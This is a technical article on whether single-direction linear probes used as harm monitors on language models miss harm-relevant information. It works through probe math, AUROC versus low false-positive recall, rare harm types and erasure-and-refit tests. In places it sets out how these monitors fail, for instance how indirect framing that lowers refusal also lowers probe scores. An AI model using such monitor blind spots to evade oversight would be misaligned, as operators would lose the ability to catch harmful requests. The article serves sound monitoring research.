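# Do single-direction activation probes miss harm-relevant information inside language models?

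## How a probe turns activations into a harm score

An activation probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's internal state and predicts a label, such as whether the user's request is harmful. The simplest probes measure how far that state lies along one fixed direction. Companies that run language models can use probes as safety monitors with very little extra computation, because the model has already computed the internal state. When the score is high, the system can withhold the reply or send the conversation to a slower, more careful check. However, the internal state consists of thousands of numbers, and a single-direction probe reduces them to one. Variation at right angles to the probe's direction does not affect the score, but it may contain information about harm.

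Probes began as a diagnostic tool. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) trained a linear classifier on each layer of image-recognition networks. They compared the classifiers to thermometers because they measure the network without influencing it. Probes of the same family now screen live traffic for misuse, including those that Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe for Google's models in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*.

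### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each layer computes an update to each token's vector and adds it to that vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream. They treat it as a communication channel because whatever one layer adds remains available to all later layers unless one of them removes it. Each layer's attention mechanism moves information from one token's residual stream to another's.

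An activation is the vector that one layer outputs for one token. It contains hundreds of numbers in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. The model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), which follows the widely used Llama design, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per activation. A 100-token prompt therefore produces 3,200 activations, or about 13 million numbers. The most basic probe uses one of those 3,200 activations.

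The choice of which token's activation to use depends partly on how attention works. A token's activation can draw on earlier tokens but not later ones, so only the last position has access to the whole input, and many probes use the activation there. Chat systems also add a few fixed template tokens after the user's text to open the model's turn. A researcher can therefore choose between the last token of the request and the last token before the reply, both of which have access to the complete request. Other probes score every token and combine the scores with a pooling rule, such as the mean.

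### The score

A single-direction probe computes

s = w·h + b

where h is the activation, w is a vector of the same length and b is a constant. The dot product w·h multiplies each number in h by the matching number in w and adds up the products. Geometrically, it measures how far h extends along the direction of w, scaled by the length of w.

Adding a vector at right angles to the probe's direction w changes the activation but not the score. For example, let w = (1, 2, −1) and b = −1. The activation h = (3, 1, 2) scores 3 + 2 − 2 − 1 = 2. The vector v = (2, 0, 2) is at right angles to w because their dot product is 2 + 0 − 2 = 0. Adding v to h gives (5, 1, 4), which scores 5 + 2 − 4 − 1 = 2. Adding 100v to h gives (203, 1, 202), which is very far from h but still scores 2. In general, w·(h + v) + b = w·h + w·v + b, so the score stays the same whenever w·v = 0.

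All the vectors at right angles to w form its orthogonal complement. If an activation vector has three numbers, the complement is a plane, and if it has 4,096, the complement has 4,095 dimensions. This size doesn't show how much information about harm the complement holds, because much of the space presumably carries grammar, topic, language and other information used to predict the next token. But the model's later layers take in the whole vector, so anything in the complement can still affect what the model writes.

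### Finding the direction

Two methods of choosing w are standard, and both start from activations with known labels. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, compare them within one pipeline. The difference-of-means method averages the activations of the harmful examples, averages those of the benign examples, and subtracts:

w = μ⁺ − μ⁻

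Finding the direction by subtraction needs no optimisation. If the examples come in matched pairs that differ only in the property of interest, the subtraction also cancels everything each pair has in common.

Logistic regression converts the score into a probability, p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), and adjusts w and b step by step until p is close to 1 on harmful examples and close to 0 on benign ones. A penalty on large weights usually limits overfitting. The result is still one vector and one constant, so logistic regression, like the difference of means, produces a single-direction probe.

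The two methods can still find different directions when a second feature, unrelated to the label, has a direction that is not at right angles to the one of interest. Marks and Tegmark (2023) explain this in *The Geometry of Truth* for probes of true and false statements. Suppose each activation has two numbers, and harm moves the first from −1 to 1. A harmless feature, such as formal writing, is present in half of each class and adds (3, 3) when present and (−3, −3) when absent. The harmful activations are then (4, 3) and (−2, −3), and the benign ones are (2, 3) and (−4, −3). The class means are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so the difference of means is (2, 0). This direction gives the harmful examples scores of 8 and −4 and the benign ones 4 and −8, so the formal benign example scores higher than the informal harmful one. Logistic regression, trained to convergence without a penalty, tilts towards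 (1, −1), a direction that gives both harmful examples a score of 1 and both benign ones −1.

The second number in this example has the same average in both classes and carries no information about harm on its own. The probe uses it to measure the harmless feature and subtract it. Marks and Tegmark tilt the difference of means in a similar way by multiplying it by the inverse of the data's covariance matrix, a table of how the numbers in the activation vary together. They recommend this correction for new data that follow the same distribution as the training data.

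The advantage can disappear outside that distribution. In *Geometry-Lite*, Sim and Park (2026) tested nine language models on seven safety benchmarks. They found that trained linear boundaries separated safe from unsafe prompts more sharply on the training mixture, but distances to the class means held up more reliably on the hardest benchmarks when those benchmarks were excluded from the training data. When a difference-of-means probe misses something, the cause may therefore be a poor choice of direction, which a different single direction could fix.

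### From score to alarm

A monitor flags an input when the score s is greater than a threshold τ. Thresholds do not transfer between probes. Bajwa and Poesio point out that logistic regression centres its scores at zero, unlike the raw difference-of-means projection, so a threshold that suits one is meaningless for the other.

One way to set τ for any probe is to use benign data. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) ran each monitor on 10,000 benign chat prompts, chose the threshold at which it flagged 1% of them, and applied the same threshold to the harmful prompts. The monitor's recall at 1% false positives is the share of harmful prompts that score above this threshold.

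Many papers report a different number, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that a random harmful example scores above a random benign one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the example with formal writing, the difference of means orders three of the four harmful-benign pairs correctly, for an AUROC of 0.75, and the tilted direction orders all four correctly, for an AUROC of 1. AUROC depends only on the ranking, so it requires no threshold and is convenient for comparing probes whose scores have different scales.

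A monitor with a high AUROC can still be useless. Suppose every harmful prompt scores above 95% of benign prompts and below the other 5%. The AUROC is 0.95, but the monitor catches no harmful prompts at a threshold that flags only the top 1% of benign prompts.

Monitors on real traffic need such strict thresholds because almost all of the traffic is benign. Suppose a service gets a million requests a day, 100 of them harmful. At a 1% false-positive rate and 80% recall, the monitor catches 80 harmful requests a day and raises about 10,000 false alarms. At a 10% false-positive rate, it raises about 100,000. AUROC averages recall over every possible false-positive rate, including the many that would produce more false alarms than any operator could handle. Kramár and colleagues accounted for this imbalance when they set thresholds for their Gemini probes, giving false alarms on ordinary traffic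 ten times the weight of missed attacks.

Published results also show a gap between AUROC and detection at a low false-positive rate. Sim and Park found an AUROC difference of only 0.014 between their multi-layer method and the best single-layer probe, but at a 3% false-positive rate the multi-layer method caught 7.9 percentage points more of the unsafe prompts. They attribute high average AUROC to easy cases with obviously harmful wording. Karne found a starker gap on harmful requests in indirect wording, where a linear probe had an AUROC of 0.91 but, at a 1% false-positive rate, flagged 43% of the requests and only 21% of those the model was willing to answer.

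### Four meanings of "harm-relevant"

The last of those figures depends on distinguishing whether a request is harmful from whether the model will answer it. "Harm-relevant information" can refer to either of these, or to two other things.

A request counts as harmful when people or a labelling model, applying some policy, judge that answering it would help someone do damage. This label stays the same whichever model receives the request.

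To infer whether a model represents a request as harmful, researchers usually look at its activations along a harm direction, which separates the activations for harmful requests from those for benign ones. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) notes that probing is correlational. A successful probe therefore shows that the activations carry the information, but not whether the model uses it.

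Compliance is a behaviour, and it can change while the intent behind a request stays fixed. Karne drew eight replies to each request and counted the request as answered if at least one complied. Gemma-4-31B-IT answered 12 of 647 harmful requests when they were worded bluntly and 340 when the same requests were worded indirectly. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, report that harmfulness and refusal are also distinct inside the model.

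A probe trained on harmful and benign prompts can pick up the model's judgment of the request, its plan to refuse, or both. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, write the score as a mixture, roughly

s = αJ + βP + error

where J is the judgment of the request and P rises with the probability that the model refuses. Detection accuracy alone cannot reveal the proportions, because well-aligned models refuse most of the plainly harmful requests and both signals then score well. The proportions matter once the two signals part. If P dominates, a persuasive framing that makes refusal less likely also lowers the score, and the monitor cannot flag a request that the model is fully willing to answer. Those are the requests for which an operator most needs a monitor.

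Deception concerns the model's own statements, and the user's request may be innocent. Labeling it takes particular care, as two test sets in Bajwa and Poesio's study show. In AI Liar, each of 27 scenarios has an honest and a deceptive example with identical questions and identical answers. Only the background information in the system prompt (the operator's instructions to the model) makes the answer deceptive. In Roleplaying, the scenario and question stay the same and the answer changes. A probe could succeed on Roleplaying by responding to the content of the answer, but this would not help it on AI Liar.

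### Five causes of a miss

When a harmful or deceptive example scores below the threshold, the probe has missed it. The low score alone is not enough to identify which of five possible causes is responsible, and they need different fixes.

The evidence may lie along a different direction in the same activation. A probe that uses a better direction, or several directions, could then recover it from that same activation.

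Harm-relevant information may also be at another token or layer. A harmful sentence in the middle of a long document can be easy to detect from the activations at its own tokens but hard to detect from those at the last token. If the last token's activations contain no information about the sentence, no choice of w there will help, but moving the probe or changing the pooling rule might.

Some evidence of harm could be non-linear. Suppose a prompt is harmful when exactly one of two features is present, so that harmful activations are (1, 0) and (0, 1) and benign ones are (0, 0) and (1, 1). Both classes have the mean (0.5, 0.5), so the difference between their means is zero and gives a probe no direction to use. Logistic regression also fails, because for any weights w and bias b, the two harmful scores have the same sum as the two benign scores, so the harmful scores cannot both exceed both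 benign scores. Separating the classes requires a probe that can respond to combinations of features.

In other cases the direction does carry evidence of harm, but harmless features also affect the score. A question about how to kill a frozen computer program may score high because of the word "kill". To avoid flagging such prompts, the operator has to raise the threshold, and politely worded harmful requests then score below it. More varied training examples may help, since they can break the correlation between the harmless features and the label.

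Finally, the model may not represent the harm at all. If it fails to decode a coded request, or lacks the information to identify a procedure as dangerous, its activations may contain nothing that distinguishes the request from a benign one. In that case, no probe on that model can detect the harm, and a monitor would need another source of information, such as a more capable model or the user's earlier conversations.

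## When one direction is enough and when it must miss something

A single-direction probe loses no information about the label if two conditions hold. Benign and harmful activations must each follow a Gaussian distribution, the many-dimensional version of the bell curve, and both distributions must have the same covariance matrix, so that the two classes form clouds of the same shape and orientation around different centres. If either condition fails, a single direction can lose information about the label.

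### Two clouds of the same shape

Let S be the shared covariance matrix. For a class with mean μ, the Gaussian density at an activation h is proportional to

exp(−½ (h − μ)ᵀS⁻¹(h − μ))

The expression (h − μ)ᵀS⁻¹(h − μ) is a squared distance from h to the class mean μ. The matrix S⁻¹ gives less weight to distance along directions in which activations vary widely.

The log-odds of harm are the logarithm of the harmful density divided by the benign density, plus a constant for how common each class is. *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026) works through the algebra. Multiplying out the two squared distances gives a term hᵀS⁻¹h in each, and because S is the same for both classes, these terms cancel. What remains is linear in h:

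log-odds = (μ⁺ − μ⁻)ᵀS⁻¹h + b

This is the score of a single-direction probe with w = S⁻¹(μ⁺ − μ⁻), known as Fisher's linear discriminant. The probability of harm depends on h only through this score, so two activations with the same score are equally likely to be harmful, however much they differ in directions orthogonal to w. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) points out that no other score, linear or not, can therefore have a higher AUROC. The same holds for recall at any fixed false-positive rate.

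The plain difference of means leaves out S⁻¹. It is still the best direction if S is a multiple of the identity matrix, meaning that activations vary equally in every direction, because S⁻¹ then only rescales the vector. With any other S, it is the best direction only if it is an eigenvector of S, meaning that it lies along one of the clouds' principal axes.

The formal-writing example from the previous section shows how much the choice of direction can affect AUROC. Suppose harm again moves the first number from −1 to 1, but formality now adds the same continuously varying amount, with a variance of 9, to both numbers. Each number also has independent noise with a variance of 1. Each number then has a variance of 10, their covariance is 9, and the difference of means is (2, 0). Multiplying the difference of means by S⁻¹ gives a direction proportional to (10, −9), which mostly cancels formality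 and raises the AUROC from 0.67 to 0.85.

The complement of this best direction, (10, −9), can still predict the label. A probe that uses (9, 10), which is at right angles to the best direction, has an AUROC of 0.59. Adding its score to the best probe's score would improve nothing, because the best probe's score already contains all the information about harm that the second score provides. Information in the complement can therefore be redundant, and extra directions can repair a miss only if they add information about harm that the probe's score lacks.

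Real activations are far from spherical. Sadeghi and Becker compared the difference of means with covariance-adjusted directions on truthfulness and sentiment in three language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. On held-out examples, the covariance-adjusted directions reached AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, while the difference of means reached 0.60 to 0.89.

The gap was much smaller for harmful prompts in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026), which studied 12 models with up to 1.3 billion parameters. The mean AUROC was 0.975 for the difference of means and 0.982 for a direction optimised to rank harmful prompts above benign ones. The two directions were on average only 9 degrees apart, but recall at a 1% false positive rate was 71% for the difference of means and 80% for the optimised direction. This improvement came from a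 better single direction, so it is not evidence that the probe needed a second one.

### A rare type of harm in another direction

The derivation assumed that harmful activations form one cloud. Suppose instead that there are two types of harm, each with its own cloud. Each activation consists of two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and every cloud has a variance of 1 in all directions. Benign activations centre on (0, 0), harm type A on (4, 0) and type B on (0, 4). Type A makes up 90% of the harmful examples. Both types are four standard deviations from the benign centre, so neither is hard to detect on its own.

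The harmful mean is 0.9 × (4, 0) + 0.1 × (0, 4) = (3.6, 0.4). Since the benign mean is zero, this is also the difference of means. Dividing it by its length, 3.62, gives w = (0.994, 0.110). Along w, each group's scores have a variance of 1. The mean scores are 0 for benign examples, 4 × 0.994 = 3.98 for type A and 4 × 0.110 = 0.44 for type B.

Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z. A threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of the benign examples. The probe catches Φ(3.98 − 2.33) = Φ(1.65), or 95%, of type A, but only Φ(0.44 − 2.33) = Φ(−1.89), or 3%, of type B.

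This failure barely lowers the AUROC. The difference between a random harmful score and a random benign score has a variance of 2, so the AUROC for each type is Φ(mean/√2). That gives Φ(2.81) = 0.998 for type A and Φ(0.31) = 0.62 for type B. Weighting these by each type's frequency gives a pooled AUROC of 0.9 × 0.998 + 0.1 × 0.62 = 0.96.

A monitor could instead use two probes, one on x₁ and one on x₂, and raise an alarm if either score exceeds 2.58. Each probe flags 0.5% of benign examples, and together they flag 1 − 0.995², or almost exactly 1%. The first probe catches Φ(4 − 2.58) = Φ(1.42), or 92%, of type A, and by symmetry the second catches 92% of type B. Covering the rare type lowers recall on the common one by about three percentage points.

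A different single direction can shift recall from one type to the other. The table compares four rules at the same 1% false-positive rate. The covariance-adjusted direction uses the average of the benign and harmful covariance matrices. The AUROC in the last row is computed from the larger of the two scores.

| Rule | Type A caught | Type B caught | All harm caught | Pooled AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
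| Difference of means, (3.6, 0.4) | 95% | 3% | 86% | 0.960 |
| Covariance-adjusted, (2.66, 1.34) | 89% | 30% | 83% | 0.985 |
| Equal weights, (1, 1) | 69% | 69% | 69% | 0.977 |
| Two probes, alarm if either fires | 92% | 92% | 92% | 0.996 |

Covariance adjustment raises recall on type B from 3% to 30%, so some of the misses were due to a poorly chosen direction. The rest are unavoidable with one direction, because tilting w towards one type tilts it away from the other, and no single direction catches more than 69% of both. AUROC is also a poor guide for choosing a direction, because equal weights score higher on it than the difference of means but catch 17 percentage points less of the harm overall.

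The log-odds show why two probes do so well here. Apart from a constant, they equal

log(0.9 e^(4x₁ − 8) + 0.1 e^(4x₂ − 8))

The larger exponential dominates the sum, so the ideal score is close to the maximum of two linear scores, and no single linear score has this form.

A single direction misses more harm as the number of types grows. Suppose 16 equally common types each lie four standard deviations from the benign centre, in directions at right angles to one another. The direction that weights them equally gives each type a mean score of 4/√16 = 1 standard deviation above the benign mean, and at a 1% false-positive rate it catches 9% of the harm. Sixteen separate probes with the same combined false-positive rate catch 78%.

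The share of a rare type that a difference-of-means probe detects also depends on the training set. If the training set contains no type B examples, the direction is (1, 0), and the probe flags type B no more often than benign examples. If it contains equal numbers of both types, the direction is (1, 1). Adding examples of a neglected type can therefore improve recall on that type while making the probe worse at detecting the types it already detected.

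### The same average but a different spread

Harmful and benign activations can also have the same mean but different variances. Suppose harmful requests push some feature x to either extreme, while benign requests keep it near the middle. The mean of x is zero in both classes, but its variance is 9 for harmful requests and 1 for benign requests. Everything else about the activations has the same distribution in both classes.

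Every linear probe then has an AUROC of 0.5. For any w, the harmful and benign scores are symmetric around the same centre, so a random harmful score is as likely to fall below a random benign score as above it. The difference of means is zero and logistic regression finds no direction, as in the earlier example of prompts that are harmful when exactly one of two features is present.

When the covariances are unequal, the squared terms in the log-odds no longer cancel. Here the log-odds are (4/9)x² plus a constant, so the best score is x², which depends only on the activation's distance from the centre. An alarm at |x| > 2.58 flags 1% of benign examples. Harmful examples have a standard deviation of 3, so the alarm catches 2Φ(−2.58/3), or 39%, of them. The AUROC of x² is 0.80.

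A linear score with chance-level AUROC can still be somewhat useful. A one-sided alarm at x > 2.33 also flags 1% of benign examples, and it catches Φ(−0.78), or 22%, of harmful ones because their distribution has a wider tail. But setting up this alarm requires knowing which axis to use, and neither standard training method would reveal it.

Some evidence suggests that language models hold this kind of information. In *MANCE*, Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026) applied linear erasure to activations labelled for gender, sycophancy or safety, taken from the middle layers of 13 language models. Linear erasure edits the activations so that no linear probe can do better than a constant guess. A small neural network trained on the edited activations still beat the constant guess by 18.6 percentage points on average. When they also removed the two directions in which the classes' covariances differed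 most, this advantage fell to 8.9 points.

Differences in spread therefore seem to account for about half of what the linear edit did not remove. The averages are weaker evidence about safety specifically. Linear erasure was already enough for sycophancy, so the remainder came from gender and safety together. The safety labels also concerned the model's replies, not users' requests.

### Too few examples to fix the direction

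So far we have assumed that the means and covariances are known exactly. In practice, a developer estimates them from examples. There are often far fewer examples than activation dimensions, and many directions then fit the training data equally well.

Two directions can fit the training data equally well but disagree on a new activation. Suppose the training set contains one harmful activation, (1, 1), and one benign activation, (−1, −1). The directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) both score the harmful activation 1 and the benign one −1. A new activation, (1, −1), scores 1 on the first direction and −1 on the second, and the training data give no reason to prefer either score.

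In general, if u is at right angles to every training activation, adding any multiple of u to w leaves all the training scores unchanged but changes the score of any new activation with a component along u. With 200 examples and 4,096 dimensions, the possible choices of u form a space of at least 3,896 dimensions. Perfect separation of the training set is also weak evidence that a probe has found anything, because when there are no more examples than dimensions, a linear probe can almost always separate them even if the labels are random.

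Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, encountered this in an image-recognition network. They trained logistic regression probes for 148 kinds of object, each with 50 images that contained the object and 50 that did not. Every probe classified its training images perfectly, but accuracy on new images averaged 81%, where chance was 50%. Without a penalty on large weights, there was also no best solution. Once w separates the examples, doubling it always reduces the loss, so the weights grow without limit and the direction they approach depends on the optimiser.

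They then tested how much the probes relied on the objects themselves. For each object, they collected images that the probe had wrongly flagged as containing it, and trained a second probe to detect those images. The second probes were trained without any images of the object, yet they identified it in new images with 74% accuracy. Most of the first probes' accuracy could therefore have come from features that accompany the object, such as its usual background. A harm probe trained on a few hundred prompts could likewise rely on accompanying features and fail on harmful prompts that lack them.

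Covariance adjustment is also limited by the same shortage of data. With fewer examples than dimensions, the estimated S has no inverse. Sadeghi and Becker therefore used (S + λI)⁻¹, where I is the identity matrix and λ sets how far the estimate moves towards equal variance in every direction. As λ approaches zero, the training examples in each class converge on the same score. This perfect separation on the training data comes from overfitting a small sample. Held-out AUROC was highest when λ was close to the average variance per dimension, which moves the estimate only part of the way towards equal variance.

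A penalty on large weights also makes the solution of logistic regression unique, but that solution gives u no weight, because adding u to w would increase the penalty without improving any training score. The difference of means has no component along u either, because it is a combination of training activations. If a new type of harm differs from benign requests only along directions like u, both probes miss it.

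### What a high AUROC can hide

The two-type example generalises into a limit on what AUROC can reveal. If a fraction q of harmful examples belongs to a type that the probe ranks at chance, and the probe ranks all the others perfectly, the pooled AUROC is

(1 − q) × 1 + q × 0.5 = 1 − q/2

Llorente-Saguer reports an average AUROC of 0.982 for the optimised direction. A probe could reach that score while failing completely to distinguish one type of harmful request from benign requests, if that type made up 3.6% of the harmful examples and the probe separated the rest perfectly. If the type made up 10%, the AUROC would still be 0.95.

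A high AUROC with low recall doesn't imply that harm occupies a second direction. Llorente-Saguer also tested ShieldGemma, a 9-billion-parameter language model trained to classify unsafe content, and found an AUROC of 0.939 with 30% recall at a 1% false positive rate. Recall was 80% to 95% when the benign prompts were ordinary instructions, but only 15% to 31% when they resembled harmful prompts. Overall recall was low largely because harmless prompts with high scores raised the threshold needed to keep false positives at 1%.

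It is mathematically possible for a single direction to miss a whole type of harm and still have an excellent AUROC, but neither the mathematics nor good probe accuracy can show whether real models arrange their activations this way. Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, argues for vision models that a successful linear probe is consistent with two different geometries. The feature may dominate the representation along a few directions, or it may be linearly readable within a much larger curved structure, most of which is orthogonal to the probe and affects how the model handles unfamiliar inputs. Telling these cases apart for harm requires measuring recall separately for each type of harm and testing whether the orthogonal complement adds information about harm beyond the probe's own score.

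## Measuring the information a direction leaves out

Researchers usually look for harm-relevant information outside a probe's direction by deleting that direction from the activations and training a second probe on what is left. They infer that the first probe left information behind if the second does well, and that the deleted direction held nearly all of the information if it does badly. Neither inference is safe, because the result depends heavily on which direction they delete. The operator of a monitor also needs to know whether the rest of the activation improves a prediction that already uses the probe's score, which is a slightly different question.

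### Removing a direction and refitting

The project-and-refit test takes a direction w, scaled to length 1, and subtracts from every activation its component along w:

h' = h − (h·w)w

For example, let w = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (2, 1). The component of h along w is h·w = 1.2 + 0.8 = 2, so h' = (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6). The edited activation has w·h' = 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. The same is true of every other edited activation, so the original probe cannot distinguish between them. The edit does not change the part of the activation at right angles to w.

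The researcher then trains a new probe on the edited training activations and measures its accuracy on the edited test activations. The test set should include prompts from sources absent from the training set, because prompts from one source often share a trait unrelated to harm. Llorente-Saguer found such a trait in two standard datasets. The harmful prompts in AdvBench all end with a punctuation mark and the benign instructions in Alpaca almost never do, so a classifier that checks only the final punctuation has an AUROC above 0.99. Llorente-Saguer therefore stripped final punctuation from every prompt.

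Llorente-Saguer's study tested 12 models, with a base, an instruction-tuned and an "abliterated" version from each of four families (Qwen2.5, Qwen3.5, Llama-3.2 and Gemma-3). Abliterated models have had their weights edited to remove the refusal direction. The study derived each harm direction from 100 AdvBench and 100 Alpaca prompts, and used another 50 of each to choose the layer. The test set added three new sources, including HarmBench and XSTest, which contains harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. The direction optimised to rank harmful prompts above benign ones had an average AUROC of 0.992 on held-out AdvBench and Alpaca prompts, and 0.961 when HarmBench replaced AdvBench. AUROCs for the abliterated models were within 0.003 of those for the instruction-tuned models, so detection did not depend on the refusal direction.

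Llorente-Saguer ran the refit tests only on the four instruction-tuned models, using two methods to reduce each prompt to one vector. Max pooling takes the largest value of each number in the vector across all tokens of the plain prompt. The other method uses the activation at the last token of the prompt after adding the chat template. For each method, Llorente-Saguer removed the difference of means and searched the remaining space for the direction that best ranked harmful prompts above benign ones.

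Every AUROC was above 0.98 before the removal. Afterwards, the average was 0.598 with max pooling, and two models were near chance at 0.516 and 0.540. With the last token, the average was 0.780. This last-token average is uncertain because the paper gives two values each for Llama (0.813 and 0.601) and Gemma (0.788 and 0.729) on what appears to be the same test. Using the lower values would reduce the average to 0.71. Recall at a 1% false positive rate fell to zero in several of the refits. Llorente-Saguer concludes that, for each way of extracting the vector, the harm signal is concentrated along one direction.

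### Equal means and linear erasure

Much of that drop follows from the choice of direction. Let δ = μ⁺ − μ⁻ be the difference of means, and remove w = δ/|δ|. The difference between the class means of the edited activations is

δ − (δ·w)w = δ − |δ|w = 0

so harmful and benign activations now have the same mean. Along any direction, the average harmful score equals the average benign score, however many directions separated the classes before the edit.

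Logistic regression fails when harmful and benign examples have the same mean activation. With zero weights and a fitted bias, the probe gives every example the same probability p, the share of examples that are harmful. Let h be an example's activation, let y be 1 for harmful examples and 0 for benign ones, and let δ be the harmful mean minus the benign mean. The gradient of the loss with respect to the weights is then the average of (p − y)h, which equals −p(1 − p)δ. This is zero when the means are equal. Because the loss is convex, a point with zero gradient is a global minimum, so no other weights give a lower loss than predicting p for every example.

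The quantity p(1 − p)δ is the cross-covariance between the label and the activation, a list of the covariances between y and each number in h. Zero cross-covariance is the condition that LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) enforces. Nora Belrose and colleagues introduced this method of linear erasure in 2023, and it meets the condition with the smallest average change to the activations. For a yes-or-no label, the edit is

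h' = h − (a·(h − m))δ, where a = Σ⁻¹δ / (δᵀΣ⁻¹δ)

Here m is the mean of all the activations and Σ is their covariance matrix. Since a·δ = 1, the class means coincide after the edit, as they do after projection. But in the formal-writing example with δ = (2, 0), projection sets the first number to zero, which also deletes the information about formality in that number. LEACE replaces the first number with 0.9 times the second, which keeps the part of the first number that formality explains.

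The LEACE condition weakens the evidence that harm occupied one direction in Llorente-Saguer's models. The study refitted its probe on the same 200 prompts used to compute the difference of means. The edit had made the class means on those prompts exactly equal, so logistic regression would have returned zero weights. The study's ranking objective could still find some signal, because equal means do not force AUROC to 0.5. For example, if three harmful examples score 1, 1 and −2 and three benign examples all score 0, the means are equal but the AUROC is 0.67. The class means could also differ again on the test prompts, many of which came from other sources.

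Refitting on fresh examples avoids this problem, but the new probe can detect information that remains only because the first direction was estimated imprecisely. In *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension*, Jin, Dong and colleagues (2026) generated vectors of 1,024 independent numbers with a label that depended only on the first, so deleting that number would have removed all information about the label. They instead estimated the difference of means from one sample, removed that direction, trained a new probe on a second sample and tested it on a third. The new probe had an AUROC of 0.881 when the first sample contained 100 examples and 0.572 when it contained 8,000.

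All of this remaining accuracy came from error in the estimated direction. Refitting on the original sample can therefore miss a real second direction, and refitting on fresh data can produce a false one. Repeating the test with larger samples helps tell these cases apart, since the accuracy from estimation error shrinks as the sample grows.

### Two copies of the label

Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, found what looks like the opposite of Llorente-Saguer's result. Jiang used small networks and formal tasks unrelated to harm: deciding whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones (parity), combining permutations of three objects, and counting how deeply brackets nest. Jiang trained five kinds of four-layer network on each task, with four random seeds each, and fitted logistic regression probes to their activations. After Jiang removed one probe direction, a refitted probe came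 within 0.02 of the original accuracy in 58 of 60 cases. For tasks with more than two possible answers, the probe has several weight vectors, and refitted probes recovered accuracy even after Jiang removed all of them.

Jiang explains the recovery with an activation that stores the label twice, h = (y, y). If the probe uses only the first number, its direction is w = (1, 0). Removing that direction leaves (0, y), and a new probe can read the second copy without error.

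The same activation can also produce a collapse. With y equal to 1 for harmful examples and 0 for benign ones, the class means are (1, 1) and (0, 0), and the difference of means is (1, 1). Removing this direction turns both (1, 1) and (0, 0) into (0, 0), so no probe of any kind can recover y. The two sets of results are compatible because Llorente-Saguer removed the difference of means, while Jiang removed logistic regression vectors, which usually point in a different direction. This explanation is derived from the LEACE condition, and neither paper established it experimentally.

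More generally, if a direction w is at an angle θ to the difference between the class means, δ, removing w leaves a difference of length |δ| sin θ. Unless w is parallel to δ, the means still differ and a new linear probe can do better than a constant guess. This is true even when w is the best possible direction and the remaining directions add nothing to its score.

When a refitted probe falls to chance after the difference of means is removed, we also learn little about a monitor that uses some other vector. Suppose an activation has two numbers, harm raises each by 2, and each has independent noise with a variance of 1. Removing the difference of means leaves only noise, so the refitted probe has an AUROC of 0.5. But at a 1% false-positive rate, a monitor that reads only the first number catches 37% of harmful examples, while one that reads the sum of both catches 69%.

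### Testing the score against the full activation

A more suitable way to test a monitor is to keep its original score and measure what the rest of the activation adds to it. Jin and colleagues call a set of linear scores sufficient if the label is independent of the rest of the activation once the scores are known. A single-direction probe loses no harm-relevant information exactly when its one score is sufficient.

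To test this, the researcher fixes w and trains two predictors of harm on the same examples. The first receives only the score s, and the second receives s and h'. The first should be flexible enough to learn any relationship between s and harm, so that the second can't do better just by making better use of s. The researcher then tests both predictors on new data, preferably from new sources, with thresholds that give the same false-positive rate. The difference in recall is the additional share of harmful examples detected by using the full activation instead of the score alone.

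The table shows the results of project-and-refit and this comparison for four cases with unlimited data. The formality case and the case with two types of harm are the continuous versions from the previous section. Type B makes up 10% of the harmful examples in the latter.

| Activation | Direction removed | AUROC of its score | AUROC after refitting | AUROC of the full activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
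| Label stored twice | (1, 0) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Harm and formality | Best direction, (10, −9) | 0.85 | 0.59 | 0.85 |
| Harm and formality | Difference of means, (2, 0) | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| Two types of harm | Difference of means, (3.6, 0.4) | 0.960 | 0.56 | 0.996 |

In the first two rows, the refitted probe does better than chance although the full activation adds nothing to the score. In the third row, the refitted probe is exactly at chance, but the full activation raises AUROC by 0.18 because a probe can use it to cancel most of the effect of formality.

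The last row hides the most serious miss. At a 1% false-positive rate, the original probe catches 3% of type B, while the direction (−0.110, 0.994), which lies in the orthogonal complement, catches 95%. But type A makes up 90% of the harmful examples and scores slightly below benign examples along this direction, so the pooled AUROC is 0.44, or 0.56 with the sign reversed. A refit that maximises AUROC would reverse the sign and catch almost none of type B.

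The second predictor has thousands more inputs than the first and may overfit, so its failure to improve on the score doesn't prove that the complement is uninformative. A shuffled control can check an apparent improvement. The researcher exchanges the vectors h' among training examples with similar scores and retrains the second predictor. The exchange breaks the vectors' connection to the label but leaves the number of inputs unchanged, so any improvement that remains cannot come from harm-relevant information in h'.

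The original direction may also have been a poor choice, as in the third row. Comparing the full activation with the best single direction, trained on the same examples, shows how much of the improvement requires more than one direction.

### Directions from different tokens

Llorente-Saguer also tested whether different pooling rules give the same harm direction. For chat-formatted prompts, the max-pooling and last-token directions were on average about 73 degrees apart at the same layer, compared with about 88 degrees between a harm direction and a random direction in these models. Yet each direction still achieved AUROCs of 0.91 or higher on vectors from the other pooling rule.

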